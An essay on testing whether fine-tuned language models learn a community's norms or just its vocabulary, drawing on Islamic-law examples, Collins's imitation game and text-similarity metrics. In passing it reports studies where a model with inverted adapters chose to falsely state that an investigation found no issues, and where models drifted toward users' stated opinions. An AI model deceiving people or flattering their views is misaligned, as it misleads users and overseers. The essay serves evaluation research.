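# Testing whether a fine-tuned language model has learned a community's norms or only its vocabulary, with domain experts as judges

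## What it would mean for a model to adopt a community's norms

A large language model is a program trained on a vast body of text to predict the next word, or piece of a word, and it writes by making these predictions one after another. Developers often fine-tune a finished model, which means training it further on a smaller set of texts from one group, such as a profession, a school of jurists or the regulars of an online forum. This group is called the target community. The model soon sounds like the group, but it may not reach the judgements the group would reach, and that is much harder to test. A community's norms are its shared standards of what counts as right, acceptable or well reasoned. A text can use all of the group's vocabulary and still break those norms.

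In an invented case from Islamic law, a man is about to lend his brother money to open a shop, and they have agreed that he will get back a little more than he lent. One answer is that the extra sum is a permissible *hiba* (gift), because *fiqh* (jurisprudence) rests contracts on mutual consent, the lender's *niyya* (intention) is kind, and the shop serves *maslaha* (the public good). Another is that he can ask only for what he lent, and that if he wants to earn from the shop, he should buy a share in it and share its losses. The second answer gives the correct ruling without any Arabic terms. Nearly any jurist would reject the learned-sounding first answer, because an increase agreed in advance on a loan is *riba* (unlawful gain), whatever the brothers call it.

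### How fine-tuning works

In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect questions with example answers and adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the example answers become more probable. The quantity they push down is the loss. For a question $x$ and an example answer made of the words $w_1, \dots, w_T$, it is

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(w_t \mid x, w_1, \dots, w_{t-1}),$$

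which grows as the model assigns lower probability to the words the expert actually wrote.

Every word has the same weight in that sum. Suppose a scholar's answer has 200 words, of which 40 belong to the field's terms and stock phrases and one gives the ruling. If training raises the probability of each stock word from 5% to 40%, the sum falls by about 83. If it raises the probability of the correct ruling from 50% to 99%, the sum falls by about 0.7. These figures are made up, but only unusual ones would make the second drop larger than the first. A model can therefore cut its loss a great deal while its probability of giving the correct ruling stays at 50%.

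The same loss can also teach judgement. Once the model has learned the stock phrases, the remaining loss is on words that depend on the case, such as the ruling, the condition attached to it and the reason that fits this loan. To predict those words for new cases, the model has to learn which facts determine them. But if every training answer that contains the word *riba* ends in a prohibition, the word alone predicts the verdict, and the loss cannot distinguish a model that has learned the rule from one that has learned the word. Only a contrast case can distinguish them, which is a test case where the community's usual words and its actual judgement point to different answers. In one such case, the brother repays exactly what he owes and then adds a present, unasked and with no prior agreement. The description still uses the words loan, brother and extra, but most jurists would allow the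 present.

Preference training uses pairs of answers, one of which the experts have marked as better. In direct preference optimisation, a common version, the loss for a pair is $-\log\sigma(\beta(\Delta_{\text{better}}-\Delta_{\text{worse}}))$. Each $\Delta$ is the logarithm of how much more probable that answer has become since this stage of training began, $\beta$ sets the strength of the effect, and $\sigma$ maps the result to between 0 and 1. Training therefore widens the gap between the two answers, but the formula doesn't include the experts' reasons for preferring one, so the model can learn any regular difference between better and worse answers, including length, tone or authorship. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (Sencar, Beka and colleagues, 2026) describes Islamic-ethics data in which authorship is such a difference, because 91% of the pairs set an expert's answer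 against a rejected answer from a model.

Both methods can run on the whole model or, with less computation, on low-rank adapters. These freeze the original weights and add a correction, built from two thin matrices, to selected weight matrices. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, an adapter of rank 4 trains about 33,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. In *Follow the Norm*, Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues (2026) attached rank-4 adapters to three open models of 9 to 12 billion parameters. They trained one set on rules of thumb about fairness and cheating, drawn from Reddit communities, and another on inverted, self-serving versions of the same rules. Two of the researchers then sorted the models' justifications in moral dilemmas without knowing which version had produced them. For the original LLaMA model, 40% of justifications cited safety rules and 40% cited moral principle. With the inverted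 adapter, 85% cited self-interest. These percentages come from only 20 answers per condition (180 across nine conditions), and the Qwen model's justifications changed much less. Still, a very small adapter can evidently change more than phrasing.

Researchers disagree about how deeply fine-tuning usually changes a model. The superficial alignment hypothesis holds that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge and abilities in its original training and that fine-tuning only selects the format of its answers. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) tries to make this hypothesis precise. In support of it, *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) cites work in which 1,000 curated examples were enough to turn a raw model into an assistant, and in which almost all the change was in discourse markers, politeness phrases and safety disclaimers. *A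 Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) interprets the literature similarly. Critics reply that performance on many tasks keeps improving with far more fine-tuning data than a change of format should need. Counting changed words reveals little about whether a model has adopted a community's norms, because adding "not" before "permissible" reverses a judgment but changes only one word in a two-hundred-word answer.

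An older result supports both views. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) examined open models fine-tuned on ChatGPT's answers. The models picked up ChatGPT's fluent, confident style and did well with human raters, although they remained weak on facts. But when the imitation data targeted a particular set of factual questions, the models closed much of the gap with ChatGPT on those questions. Those models are long obsolete, but the first thing to ask about any fine-tuned model is still what its training examples cover.

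### Five things that may change

Fine-tuning most easily changes a model's vocabulary. The evidence for this change is that the fine-tuned model uses the community's terms more often than a baseline model, the same model without the community's data, does on the same questions. Nguyen and colleagues compared keyword frequencies in the inverted training texts and in the resulting models' output, and found correlations of 0.81 to 0.90. But even members of a community can use the same word to make different judgements. *Sacred or Synthetic?* (2025), a test of models on religious questions, notes that *wajib* has a specific legal meaning in the Hanafi school of Islamic law, while in other schools it is equivalent to *fard*, another term of obligation. The same words can also support opposing norms. All the LLaMA versions in the Reddit-rules experiment wrote of setting boundaries, and the one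 with the inverted adapter favoured "set clear boundary" as a reason for withholding information.

Stance is the position an answer takes, as distinct from its words. To show that a model's stance has changed, a test needs questions from outside the training data, members' verdicts on those questions, and a scorer who ignores phrasing. *SAHM* (2026), a benchmark for Arabic financial and Islamic-law reasoning, has a scoring sheet of this kind for fatwas, the rulings jurists give on questions put to them. The grader, a language model, compares an answer with a reference fatwa and must not mark down paraphrase if the ruling and its constraints are preserved. Up to four points go to the ruling together with its key justification, two to conditions and exceptions, and two to accuracy, which includes not indirectly permitting *riba* (usury). The Arabic-laden answer to the brothers would lose most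 of these points. One weakness is that the ruling and justification are scored together, so the score does not clearly show when a correct verdict has a bad reason behind it.

A model's reasons need to be tested separately from its verdicts. Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, distinguish mentioning a relevant consideration from incorporating it into the reasoning, and warn that scoring sheets can reward a model for merely listing considerations. Sencar and colleagues likewise wanted Islamic concepts to shape an answer's framing, reasoning and conclusion, not just appear in a few added references. A natural way to check is to change the facts of the case. If a model's stated reason for judging the loan unlawful is that the brothers agreed the increase beforehand, its verdict should reverse when the agreement is removed, but not when the shop is changed to a bakery.

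A model's stated reasons can fail to match its choices even when it hasn't been trained on a particular community. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models six classical moral dilemmas and had AI judges sort more than 600 answers by Kohlberg's stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment to following universal principles. The judges placed 86% of the answers in the top two stages, compared with roughly 20% for people, and the models' stages barely varied between dilemmas. The researchers call this moral ventriloquism, but the data don't establish that, since a person with settled principles might also reason at the same stage about a stolen loaf and a runaway trolley. More relevant here, most models chose actions that broadly matched their stated reasons, but a few, including GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Scout, gave high-stage reasons for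 choices that fit a lower stage.

A model may also learn a norm without learning when it applies. On *IslamicMMLU* (2026), a benchmark of Islamic knowledge, some errors came from giving one school's ruling when the question had specified another school. Kierans and colleagues note that a system must work out which features of a situation matter before it can apply any norm, and that an evaluation covers only the features its designers anticipated. A model that found *riba* in every question about money would score well on a test made up entirely of *riba* cases. The test therefore has to mix cases inside the norm's range, at its edge and well outside it, without labels showing which are which.

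Adopting a norm also means acting on it. Nguyen and colleagues instructed their models to choose an action rather than judge whether something was wrong. In one scenario, the model could reveal that executives had intervened in a decision or state that the investigation had found no issues. The original LLaMA and the version with the ordinary Reddit rules both chose disclosure. The version with the inverted rules chose the false statement and gave ordinary professional reasons, citing confidentiality and reputational damage. This is better evidence than an opinion about lying, though the choice is still hypothetical. Stronger evidence would come from giving a model tools and a task where the norm interferes with finishing the task and no one has mentioned the norm.

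### Knowing, stating and following

In the limited sense needed for testing, a model knows a norm if it answers questions about the norm correctly. It states the norm if it correctly brings up the norm when responding to a case. It follows the norm if its verdicts and choices fit the norm across cases, including cases where nobody mentions the norm and cases where another instruction conflicts with it.

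Recent models do well on tests of knowledge before anyone fine-tunes them. Gemini 3 Flash scored 93.8% on *IslamicMMLU* and 89.1% on its jurisprudence section, although no model exceeded 76.7% on questions that compare the schools. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) has frontier models write marking schemes for the analysis of moral cases, and finds that these capture 83–89% of the considerations in schemes written by people. The paper concludes that other researchers have overstated their evidence of poor moral reasoning. The evidence supports this, at least for the ability to identify what is relevant to a case, but listing considerations doesn't show that a model would weigh them as a particular community would.

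If the model already has most of the knowledge, fine-tuning mainly needs to get it to state and follow the norms, and a prompt may do some of that too. When Nguyen and colleagues gave the original LLaMA a norm-breaking system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation), self-interest appeared in 85% of its justifications, the same share that the inverted adapter had produced without one. An honesty prompt led every version, including the inverted one, to cite moral principle in all the coded answers. A fair comparison should therefore include the baseline model with a good prompt, and researchers who claim that a model has adopted a norm should report which instructions it still follows the norm under.

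### Whose standard

"The community's judgement" can mean what its members think on average, or a standard that its recognised experts uphold. Kierans and colleagues formalise the difference as two tasks. The first is to predict $P(j \mid q, \pi)$, the distribution of judgements $j$ that a population $\pi$ would give on a question $q$. The second is to produce a judgement together with a justification that validly derives it from the principles of a theory $T$, applied to the relevant features of the case. They have moral theories such as Kant's in mind, but $T$ could also be a legal school or a professional code. A model can succeed at either task and fail at the other wherever the population's judgements differ from those the theory implies.

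If a survey found that most Muslim shopkeepers see no harm in a small agreed surplus between brothers, a model of average opinion should reproduce that finding, but the jurists' ruling would not change. Sencar and colleagues state that their data do not represent the distribution of opinion among Muslims. On an online forum, average opinion and the authoritative standard can nearly coincide, because the members' votes may be the only standard. Researchers have to state which of the two their model is meant to reproduce, since agreement with one is not evidence of agreement with the other. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar object that existing evaluations of moral competence mainly test whether models match human judgements.

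An expert standard is harder to measure than average opinion because there is usually no answer key. Kierans and colleagues find no resource that systematically records any one moral theory's principles, how they apply in different contexts and what counts as applying them correctly, so each team that builds a benchmark makes up its own. A specialised field adds new questions, details that decide the answer, and cases with more than one acceptable answer. Lay readers are a poor substitute for experts, since raters liked confident models that merely imitated ChatGPT, and *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* called for domain experts for this reason. Some communities require experts whether or not lay readers would do. *IslamicLegalBench* (2026) reports the International Islamic Fiqh Academy's position that qualified scholars must vet whatever an AI system produces on religious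 matters. Where a key does exist, as in the reference fatwas of *SAHM*, it consists of earlier rulings by people with the standing to give them.

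## Why community members are asked to judge

Some communities insist on their own scholars as judges because of the scholars' standing. Even a group with no recognised authorities has reason to ask its members, because outsiders often can't see the mistakes. Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models eroding science understanding*, set up two versions of ChatGPT 5.1 to answer physics questions, one about gravitational waves and the other about the fine structure constant, which sets the strength of electromagnetism. The team did not retrain the model, but gave each version ten papers from viXra, an archive of "alternative" physics, and told it to treat them as authoritative. Two physicists then marked the answers out of ten. On six questions about gravitational waves, they gave ordinary ChatGPT between 6 and 10 and the fringe version between 0 and 2. The physicists had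 picked the fringe papers themselves, so they probably recognised which answers drew on them, but this can't explain much of such a wide gap. The team's non-physicists report that they could not have told the difference without help.

This admission is odd because one of the non-physicists was Harry Collins, a sociologist who has twice passed for a gravitational-wave physicist. The remark presumably refers to his colleagues or to the fine structure constant. How Collins passed, and what that proved, matter to anyone who wants to test a language model in the same way.

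### Talking like a practitioner

Collins has long studied how much of a practice an outsider can learn by talking to the people who do it. In *Expertise Revisited I*, Collins and Evans (2015) call the result interactional expertise, the ability to talk the language of a practice with understanding. People acquire it through long immersion in the practitioners' talk. Contributory expertise is the ability to do the thing itself, such as building a detector. Practitioners normally have both, since they also talk to each other. A coach who never played the sport, or a specialist journalist, may have only interactional expertise.

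The theory depends on the claim that a group could not develop its language without doing the things the language is about, but an individual can learn the language from the group without doing them. Collins gives the example of a lion cub that could talk. Lions don't sit as we do, so a society of lions would have no concept of a chair like ours, but a talking cub brought up among people would learn to recognise chairs. His human example is Madeleine, whom the neurologist Oliver Sacks described as almost totally disabled from birth yet completely fluent.

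Collins and Evans derive from this what they call the strong interactional hypothesis, which holds that someone who has only ever talked about a practice can, in principle, become indistinguishable from a practitioner in any test that uses language alone. They offer it as a bold conjecture and admit that Sacks's account is weak support for it. It is also hard to test, because people who fail may not have had enough exposure to the talk, and some of those who pass may have picked up part of the practice along the way.

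Collins does not think a language model is the perfect candidate for interactional expertise, even though it has only language to learn from. By language he means a social activity full of tacit knowledge, which members use without being able to spell it out. One of his examples is a 1996 paper in which the physicist Joseph Weber linked his early claims to have detected gravitational waves with bursts of gamma rays. Specialists in the field ignored it. For Collins and Evans, the minimum for interactional expertise includes knowing which papers the specialists take seriously, without needing a formal explanation. An outsider is unlikely to guess the reputation of a paper like Weber's from its text.

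*Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) sets out the current dispute. Collins and Thorne argue that language models cannot at present reach this kind of knowledge, because it forms in the spoken conversation of small, closed groups. Budding argues that models can acquire tacit knowledge in a technical sense, which concerns the structure of a system's internal states. The two claims are compatible, since a network could have the right kind of structure without ever having had access to the conversations. Collins and Thorne's objection has much less force for an online forum, which conducts nearly all its business in writing, than for a physics collaboration or a circle of jurists who settle questions in informal conversation.

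### The imitation game

Collins and Evans test for interactional expertise with a version of Alan Turing's imitation game in which all the players are people. A judge who belongs to the group writes questions, and two hidden respondents answer in writing. One is a real member answering as herself, and the other is a pretender answering as he thinks a member would. The judge decides from the answers which respondent is the member. Researchers repeat this with many judges, and if the judges do no better than guessing, the pretenders have passed.

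The design uses community members as judges and as a comparison. The judge has to be a member to know what to ask and what a good answer looks like. Both the model and another member answer questions, because experts disagree and sometimes answer poorly, and a judge who saw only the model's answers might reject things that half her colleagues would say.

The results with people are mixed. In the late 1980s Collins tried to show that women are better than men at spotting men who pretend to be women, and failed. With a better design, researchers later found that judges of both sexes identify the pretenders more often than chance. From 2004 Collins and Evans tested people with colour blindness and people with perfect pitch, and later compared Christians with non-Christians. In 2007 they tested people who had been blind from a very early age. They did not really believe their hypothesis and expected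 it to fail with this group, but to their surprise it did not.

Collins passed as a gravitational-wave physicist after nearly a decade among the researchers. He and Evans acknowledge that the organisers banned mathematical and algebraic questions, and that nobody asked personal ones, such as who had supervised the respondent's doctorate. The organisers also removed obvious marks of style from the dialogues and asked the judges to attend only to content. The ban on mathematics is a large concession, since physicists do much of their reasoning in it. His passing therefore shows that he could discuss the field as a physicist would in words, without equations.

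Editing the style of the answers would help in a test of a fine-tuned model, because it stops the community's stock phrases from counting in the model's favour and the model's layout habits from identifying it. Researchers have since used a model as the pretender, most notably in an experiment with experts on the philosopher Daniel Dennett.

### An argument about noise

A transcript from 2000 better shows what Collins had learned. He was arguing with Barry Barish, the director of LIGO, the American project to detect gravitational waves using laser instruments with 4-kilometre arms. Drawing on the views of Bob Spero, a disaffected LIGO scientist, Collins claimed that the team needed to do more basic research on noise in its prototype, which had 40-metre arms, before it could build the big machines with confidence.

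Barish's answer seemed decisive. A gravitational wave changes an arm's length $L$ by a small amount $\Delta L$, and the fractional change is $h = \Delta L / L$. If noise limits the smallest detectable $\Delta L$ to the same value in the prototype and LIGO, an arm a hundred times longer can detect an $h$ a hundred times smaller. The prototype had already come close to the noise level that LIGO needed, so the extra length would provide nearly all the remaining improvement, and there could be no unknown source of noise.

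When he annotated the transcript, Collins stopped at this point and challenged his readers to work out what he said next. Most readers who have followed the argument probably can't. He asked whether the prototype had been "power-recycled", meaning that mirrors send unused laser light back into the instrument to strengthen the beam. It had not, so Collins asked why LIGO needed power recycling if only the length mattered. Barish explained that the longer instrument needed more light to reduce shot noise, the random error from counting a limited number of photons. Collins asked whether some noise might depend on the configuration. "Of course," said Barish, though he insisted that this would be technical noise, tedious to remove but not fundamental.

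Someone who had only memorised the words interferometer, shot noise and power recycling could not have made that reply. Collins had to notice that Barish's argument assumed that only the length changed, and know of something else that would change. Barish did not concede, and Collins later wrote that the decision was properly Barish's because Barish had to take responsibility for it. The exchange still shows the kind of question a member can use to test an apparent colleague. This particular question would now be a poor test for a language model, since the transcript has been online for years and a model may have been trained on it.

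### Passing without agreeing

In a 2011 post for Econlib, the economist Bryan Caplan proposed a similar test for political views, which he called the ideological Turing test. He was responding to Paul Krugman's claim in an interview that liberals can explain what conservatives think, while conservatives cannot do the same for liberals. Caplan, a libertarian, would join five liberal social scientists with doctorates in a chat room. Liberal readers would question all six for an hour and then vote on who was not really a liberal. Krugman would do the same among five libertarians, with libertarian readers voting. Caplan offered to bet that he would fool more voters than Krugman.

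He wanted the contestants to come from the same field, because Krugman's inability to explain a libertarian philosopher's views would prove little. One commenter argued that the voters should come from the side being imitated, because a liberal pretending to be a conservative will probably fool other liberals more easily than conservatives.

The legal scholar Ilya Somin, also a libertarian, soon tried a rough version by writing liberal arguments on a blog. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Assessing My Ideological Turing Test* (2011), he reported that more readers thought he had failed than succeeded. The readers already knew his politics, so it wasn't really a Turing test. Somin also thought he had used too little aggressive rhetoric. If he was right, some readers were judging his tone, which is the same problem with asking people whether a model "sounds like us".

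If Caplan had won his bet, the voters' failure to spot him would have shown that he knew what liberals believe and how they argue for it. He would still have been a libertarian, and he would have gone on voting and advising as before. Caplan designed the test to find people who can state a view well and still reject it, so a pass cannot show that the contestant shares the view.

This argument doesn't fully apply to models. A human pretender has his own opinions to return to after the game, but a fine-tuned model may have no separate opinions. If it gave the community's answers in every setting, without anyone asking it to play a part, it would be hard to say what more sharing the norms could require. But few models are that consistent. When Nguyen and colleagues put a norm-breaking instruction before the conversation, most of the original LLaMA's justifications turned to self-interest. Like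 a human pretender, a model can stop playing its part, and an imitation game run under a single set of instructions will not reveal when.

### What a pass leaves open

Collins and Evans say they do not propose the imitation game as the criterion of interactional expertise, although critics have read them that way. Most of their experiments compare the pass rates of whole groups, which don't measure any one person's expertise, and a real game may set an impossibly high standard for someone with a year or two of fieldwork. They accept that Collins's own pass showed his expertise, to the extent that the test was reasonable. They suggest that people who claim the expertise without having passed ask which kinds of question they would fail and whether those failures undermine their claims. The same advice applies to models, because a model could fool jurists on four questions in five and fail every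 question about inheritance, and an overall pass rate would hide this.

A finding that judges could not identify the model can also mean that there were too few judges. Suppose 20 jurists each see one pair of answers. At least 15 must identify the model correctly to rule out guessing at the usual 5% level. If each jurist has a 65% chance of identifying it, at least 15 will succeed only about one time in four. In the other three-quarters of such studies, researchers would report that the jurists did no better than chance.

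Another objection, which a bigger panel won't answer, is that a model can perform well without being competent. The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's underlying knowledge, from performance, what the speaker produces on a given occasion. In a 2026 paper in *Nature*, Julia Haas and colleagues apply the distinction to moral judgement in language models. As co-author Joshua May, a philosopher, explained to UAB Reporter (2026), a model performs well if its answers are morally appropriate, and it is competent if it bases those answers on morally relevant considerations. May doesn't think current systems are competent in this sense, though he thinks future ones might be.

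We usually infer people's competence from their performance. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that Haas and colleagues find this inference problematic for models because a good answer may come from reasoning about the problem or from reproducing patterns in the training data, and it is difficult to tell which. They call this the facsimile problem, and it affects the imitation game directly. Collins could not have memorised a good answer to every question a physicist might ask, so the practical way to pass was to understand the physics. But a model trained on thousands of fatwas may have had many examples of the brothers' loan, or something very close to it, in its training data, so a jurist who finds its answer flawless has learned little about how it would handle a contract nobody has written about.

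It is just as easy to underestimate what a model has learned. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a child who fails a test of understanding other people's false beliefs because its wording confuses her. A model may likewise fail because it can't answer in the required format, even though it assigns a higher probability to the right answer than to the wrong one. Researchers also often give human participants instructions and practice rounds that they don't give to models. If judges identify the model by its bullet points, the difference they have found between it and community members may have nothing to do with norms.

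### Asking harder questions

One reply to the facsimile problem is to ask more searching questions. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* leaves the philosophical dispute about competence open and divides moral reasoning into abilities that a judge can examine separately: identifying the relevant facts, turning them into moral considerations, weighing those considerations and recommending an action that fits the result. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) goes further and challenges the individual steps using argumentation schemes, common patterns of argument that each come with a list of critical questions. The idea is that a mere imitation of reasoning should fail when someone attacks a particular inference. In the case of the loan, a jurist might ask, much as Collins did with Barish, whether the ruling depends on the lender's intention and what would follow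 if the lender were a stranger with equally kind intentions.

A model that is only imitating may still answer such questions well, because it may have read many good answers to them too. But the more specific the challenge, the less likely a ready-made answer exists. Haas and colleagues therefore want researchers to ask new questions and to repeat each one in different wordings and formats. They cite a case in which models gave opposite answers to identical questions depending on whether the format was multiple choice or a brief open reply.

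Some evidence suggests that harder questions expose models' weaknesses. Hendy, Guyot and colleagues criticise the field's reliance on prepackaged moral scenarios. In their experiments, models did better than non-experts on standard cases, but several did worse when the relevant features were mixed with irrelevant detail.

*Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs* (Tennant, Henke and colleagues, 2026) tested consistency on a much larger scale. The researchers simulated 48,000 conversations with four models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro. In each, a scripted user described one of 200 dilemmas, gave a reason for acting and a reason against, and asked what to do. The researchers varied the order of the reasons and whether they came in one message or two. Some users also stated their own opinion, and some added a remark about the weather or a relevant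 new fact. An AI judge scored how strongly the model recommended the action. On a sample of answers, its scores exactly matched those of human raters 86% of the time, while the raters matched each other 94% of the time.

Mentioning the weather made no difference, and the models mostly responded sensibly to relevant new facts. This seems to conflict with Hendy and colleagues' finding, but ignoring a remark about the weather is easier than picking out the one important detail in a cluttered story. Other changes that should have been irrelevant did affect the judgements. Reversing the order of the reasons changed the judgement in 13–22% of cases, depending on the model, and splitting them across messages changed it in 10–24%. When the reasons came in separate messages, the judgement tended to follow the later one. Three of the four models also shifted towards the user's stated opinion, by 2–6.5%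 of the scale on average, while Claude showed no significant shift.

A judge in an ordinary imitation game could miss this inconsistency, because each conversation might read as careful moral advice and the problem appears only when someone compares two versions of the same case. It is less clear how much the inconsistency counts against the models. The researchers tested only models, and they chose dilemmas on which reasonable people disagree, where a small change can easily alter the verdict. People are also sensitive to order, so the results don't show that a community's own members would be more consistent.

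Consistency is not enough either. Tennant and colleagues deliberately do not say which verdicts are correct, so a model that always permitted *riba* would do very well on their measures. A judge has to know which changes to a case should change the ruling, and a community member who knows this can write contrast cases as well as judge the answers. Collins and colleagues asked several models to write up a supposed LIGO detection of a black hole of 1,000 solar masses merging with a neutron star of 10 solar masses. Only one or two models objected that a neutron star cannot be that heavy, and none noticed that the signal's frequency would be too low for LIGO to detect. Newer models may well catch both errors. Collins, who came up with the question, is not a physicist but had spent 45 years among physicists.

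## What measurements of the text can show

Expert judges are slow and expensive, so researchers often start with a program that compares the model's text with the community's and can score thousands of answers overnight. But most of the usual scores improve as soon as a model learns the community's vocabulary, so they are weak evidence of whether its judgement has changed too.

### What the usual measures count

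In the example of the brothers' loan, suppose a jurist has written, "An agreed increase on a loan is riba, so it is not permissible." Before fine-tuning, a model answers, "Yes, a small extra payment agreed between brothers is fine." Afterwards it answers, "An agreed increase on a loan is not riba, so it is permissible." The model now uses the jurist's vocabulary but still gives the wrong ruling.

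Word overlap is the simplest measure. BLEU and ROUGE, its usual versions, count the words or short runs of words that an answer shares with a reference text. Three of the ten words in the model's first answer also occur in the jurist's sentence, while all thirteen words of the second answer do. Considering word order hardly helps, because twelve of the thirteen words are in the same order. A correct answer in plain words, "He may ask back only what he lent," scores zero because it shares no words with the jurist's sentence.

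Embedding similarity is meant to solve this problem. An encoder, a separate small model, turns each text into a list of numbers called an embedding, and texts on similar subjects get similar lists. The usual score is the cosine of the angle between two lists. With this score, the plain answer would get some credit. But developers train many encoders to give related sentences similar embeddings, so a sentence about loans, increases and *riba* will probably score as similar to the jurist's, whichever ruling it states.

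A third option is to train a classifier on posts of known origin and count how many of the model's texts it attributes to the community. A classifier can use any feature that separates the groups, and the word *riba* separates jurists from most other people more reliably than a verdict does. The classifier would probably attribute the model's second answer to a jurist, even though that answer gives the same ruling as the first.

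Perplexity measures how well the model predicts text that community members wrote. It is $e^{L}$, where $L$ is the loss used in supervised fine-tuning, and lower values mean better predictions. A perplexity of 10 means, roughly, that each next-word prediction is as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely words. In the earlier invented example of a scholar's answer, learning the stock words cuts perplexity by about a third, and learning the correct ruling cuts it by about 0.3%.

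### Comparing a synthetic community with the real one

Chu, He and colleagues (2024), in *Improving and Assessing the Fidelity of Large Language Models Alignment*, used several such measures on fine-tuned models. They collected 2.6 million tweets about dieting, body image and eating disorders, grouped the users by who retweeted whom, and labelled six communities, including one that promoted eating disorders and one that opposed them. For each community, they fine-tuned a copy of Llama-3 on up to 10,000 of its tweets, paired with instructions such as "What would you tweet?" They added 52,000 general examples so the model would still follow other instructions.

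Each copy then generated 400 tweets on each of 27 topics, and the team compared them with the original tweets. The baseline was Llama-3 without the fine-tuning, given 250 of the community's tweets in its prompt.

A classifier trained on real tweets identified the right community for 74% of unseen real tweets, 75% of the fine-tuned models' tweets and 59% of the prompted model's. The team also measured the distance between the embeddings of each synthetic corpus and those of the original, based on the centre and spread of each set. The fine-tuned models' tweets were closer to the originals, with distances of 0.37 to 0.54, compared with 1.00 to 1.42 for the prompted model's. For most communities, they were also closer in emotional tone and toxicity.

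All the models wrote about the same 27 topics, so the classifier couldn't rely on the assigned topic alone. But the communities differ in much more than their values (one mostly discusses weight-loss drugs), and an accuracy figure for all six doesn't show how well the classifier separates the two that disagree about eating disorders. The distance measure also doesn't account for what each text responds to. A model that approved of everything the community condemned, and vice versa, might produce a cloud with much the same shape and position.

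The human checks do not show whether the model learned the community's norms either. One annotator with expertise in eating disorders on social media preferred the fine-tuned model's tweet in 225 of 300 pairs, but the criteria were in-group language, typical themes, capitalisation and coherence. Two experts also labelled 360 tweets as harmful or not. Their agreement beyond chance, measured by kappa, was only 0.38, where 1 is perfect. They agreed on a category of harm for just 34 tweets, which included human, prompted and fine-tuned text.

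Chu and colleagues also gave the fine-tuned models a screening questionnaire for eating disorders, which seems a better test because a questionnaire is very different from a tweet. On the questionnaire's main scale, where higher scores mean greater risk, the model for the community that promoted eating disorders scored 45.0 and the model for the community that opposed them scored 13.3. However, the prompt named each model's community, and a model without the fine-tuning might have produced suitable answers just from the name "Pro Eating Disorder". No community members filled in the questionnaire, so the team could compare the results only with its own impression of the communities.

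Llama-3 is now an old model, but the procedure of training, generating and comparing would work with any successor. Later work has shown more clearly that the scores mean little without something to compare them with.

### How high a random answer scores

*RECOM* (Krishnappa, Das and colleagues, 2026) tested the measures themselves. The questions came from r/AskReddit, a large Reddit forum for open-ended questions, and were posted in September 2025, after the training data of all the tested models ended. Five open models of 7 to 10 billion parameters, none fine-tuned on the forum, answered in under 50 words. The researchers removed questions that any model had refused, which left 11,528. They compared each answer with every direct reply in the thread, typically about 14.

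They then repeated the comparison, pairing each thread with the same model's answer to a different question. The swapped answers have the same fluency, style and length, but they don't address the thread's question. In the table, the ranges cover the five models, and the last column gives the average across them.

| Measure | Answer to this question | Answer to another question |
|---|---|---|
| Shared words (BLEU-1) | 21.1–22.6% | 16.6% |
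| Word-by-word embedding match (BERTScore F1) | 85.3–86.6% | 84.3% |
| Whole-answer embedding similarity (cosine) | 28.6–29.2% | 4.7% |
| Sentences that follow from a reply | 1.9–3.6% | 0.5% |
| Sentences that contradict a reply | 21.8–35.9% | 23.9% |

An answer about an entirely different topic gets a BERTScore of 84%, so a score of 86% is little evidence that a model closely matches the community.

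Cosine similarity separates real answers from swapped ones much better than BERTScore precision, which measures how well a reply covers the words of the answer. The gap between real and swapped answers is about 2 in Cohen's $d$ for cosine similarity and about 0.8 for BERTScore precision. Cohen's $d$ is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores, and 0.8 already counts as large. But cosine similarity gave the five models almost identical scores, with no two more than 0.1 apart in $d$, while BERTScore precision seemed to rank them, with a gap of up to 0.63.

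Most of that ranking came from answer length. Qwen's answers averaged 12 words and Llama's 33, and a short reply can more easily cover all the words of a short answer. When the researchers controlled for length, the largest gap fell from 0.63 to 0.09. Another measure, MoverScore, kept its moderate gap of about 0.35 but was worse than cosine at telling real answers from swapped ones. Krishnappa and colleagues call this a trade-off between validity and discrimination. They suspect it arises because training encoders to pull all on-topic text together also erases the differences between on-topic answers.

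The trade-off is less certain than the case for a random baseline, because the researchers had no independent ranking of the five models. The models may be about equally good, and three AI judges also found little difference between them. Either way, fine-tuning could raise a model's BERTScore precision just by shortening its answers. The forum's replies have a median of 17 words, so a model trained on them will probably write shorter answers.

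The contradiction score in the last row comes from a classifier that labels each sentence of an answer as following from a reply, contradicting it or neither. It should be the most useful score here because it concerns what a text claims, but three of the five models contradicted the community's replies more often than the randomly swapped answers did, two of them by at least ten percentage points. The other two did so as often as the swapped answers or slightly less. The forum's questions may partly explain this. Asked which game it had played for hundreds of hours without finishing, one model answered "World of Warcraft", and a classifier could easily count this as contradicting everyone who named a different game. The researchers also warn that the classifier was used on text unlike its training data. It might do better with legal rulings, but someone would have to check that against jurists'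 own readings.

Even the random baseline is too easy to beat to test norms. Krishnappa and colleagues acknowledge that beating it shows only that an answer matches the topic. A jurist's model should have to beat answers that discuss the same loan in the same terms but give the wrong ruling. On word overlap, the invented answer about *riba* would be almost impossible to beat.

### Knowing the terms

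Perplexity averages over every word, including those unrelated to the field. Sharma, Wolfers and Yıldız (2025) avoid this in *From Raw Corpora to Domain Benchmarks* by testing only the field's own terms. Their program extracts about 300 keywords from the abstracts of scientific papers, finds sentences related to each keyword and cuts each sentence off just before a specialist term. One sentence about reinforcement learning, a method that trains systems by reward, stops after "involved the use of an Experience", where the correct next word is "Replay".

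The score is the average rank of the right word in the model's list of predictions, excluding the highest and lowest fifth of ranks. The researchers prefer rank to probability because a model's probabilities are a poor measure of what it has learned, especially after chat training.

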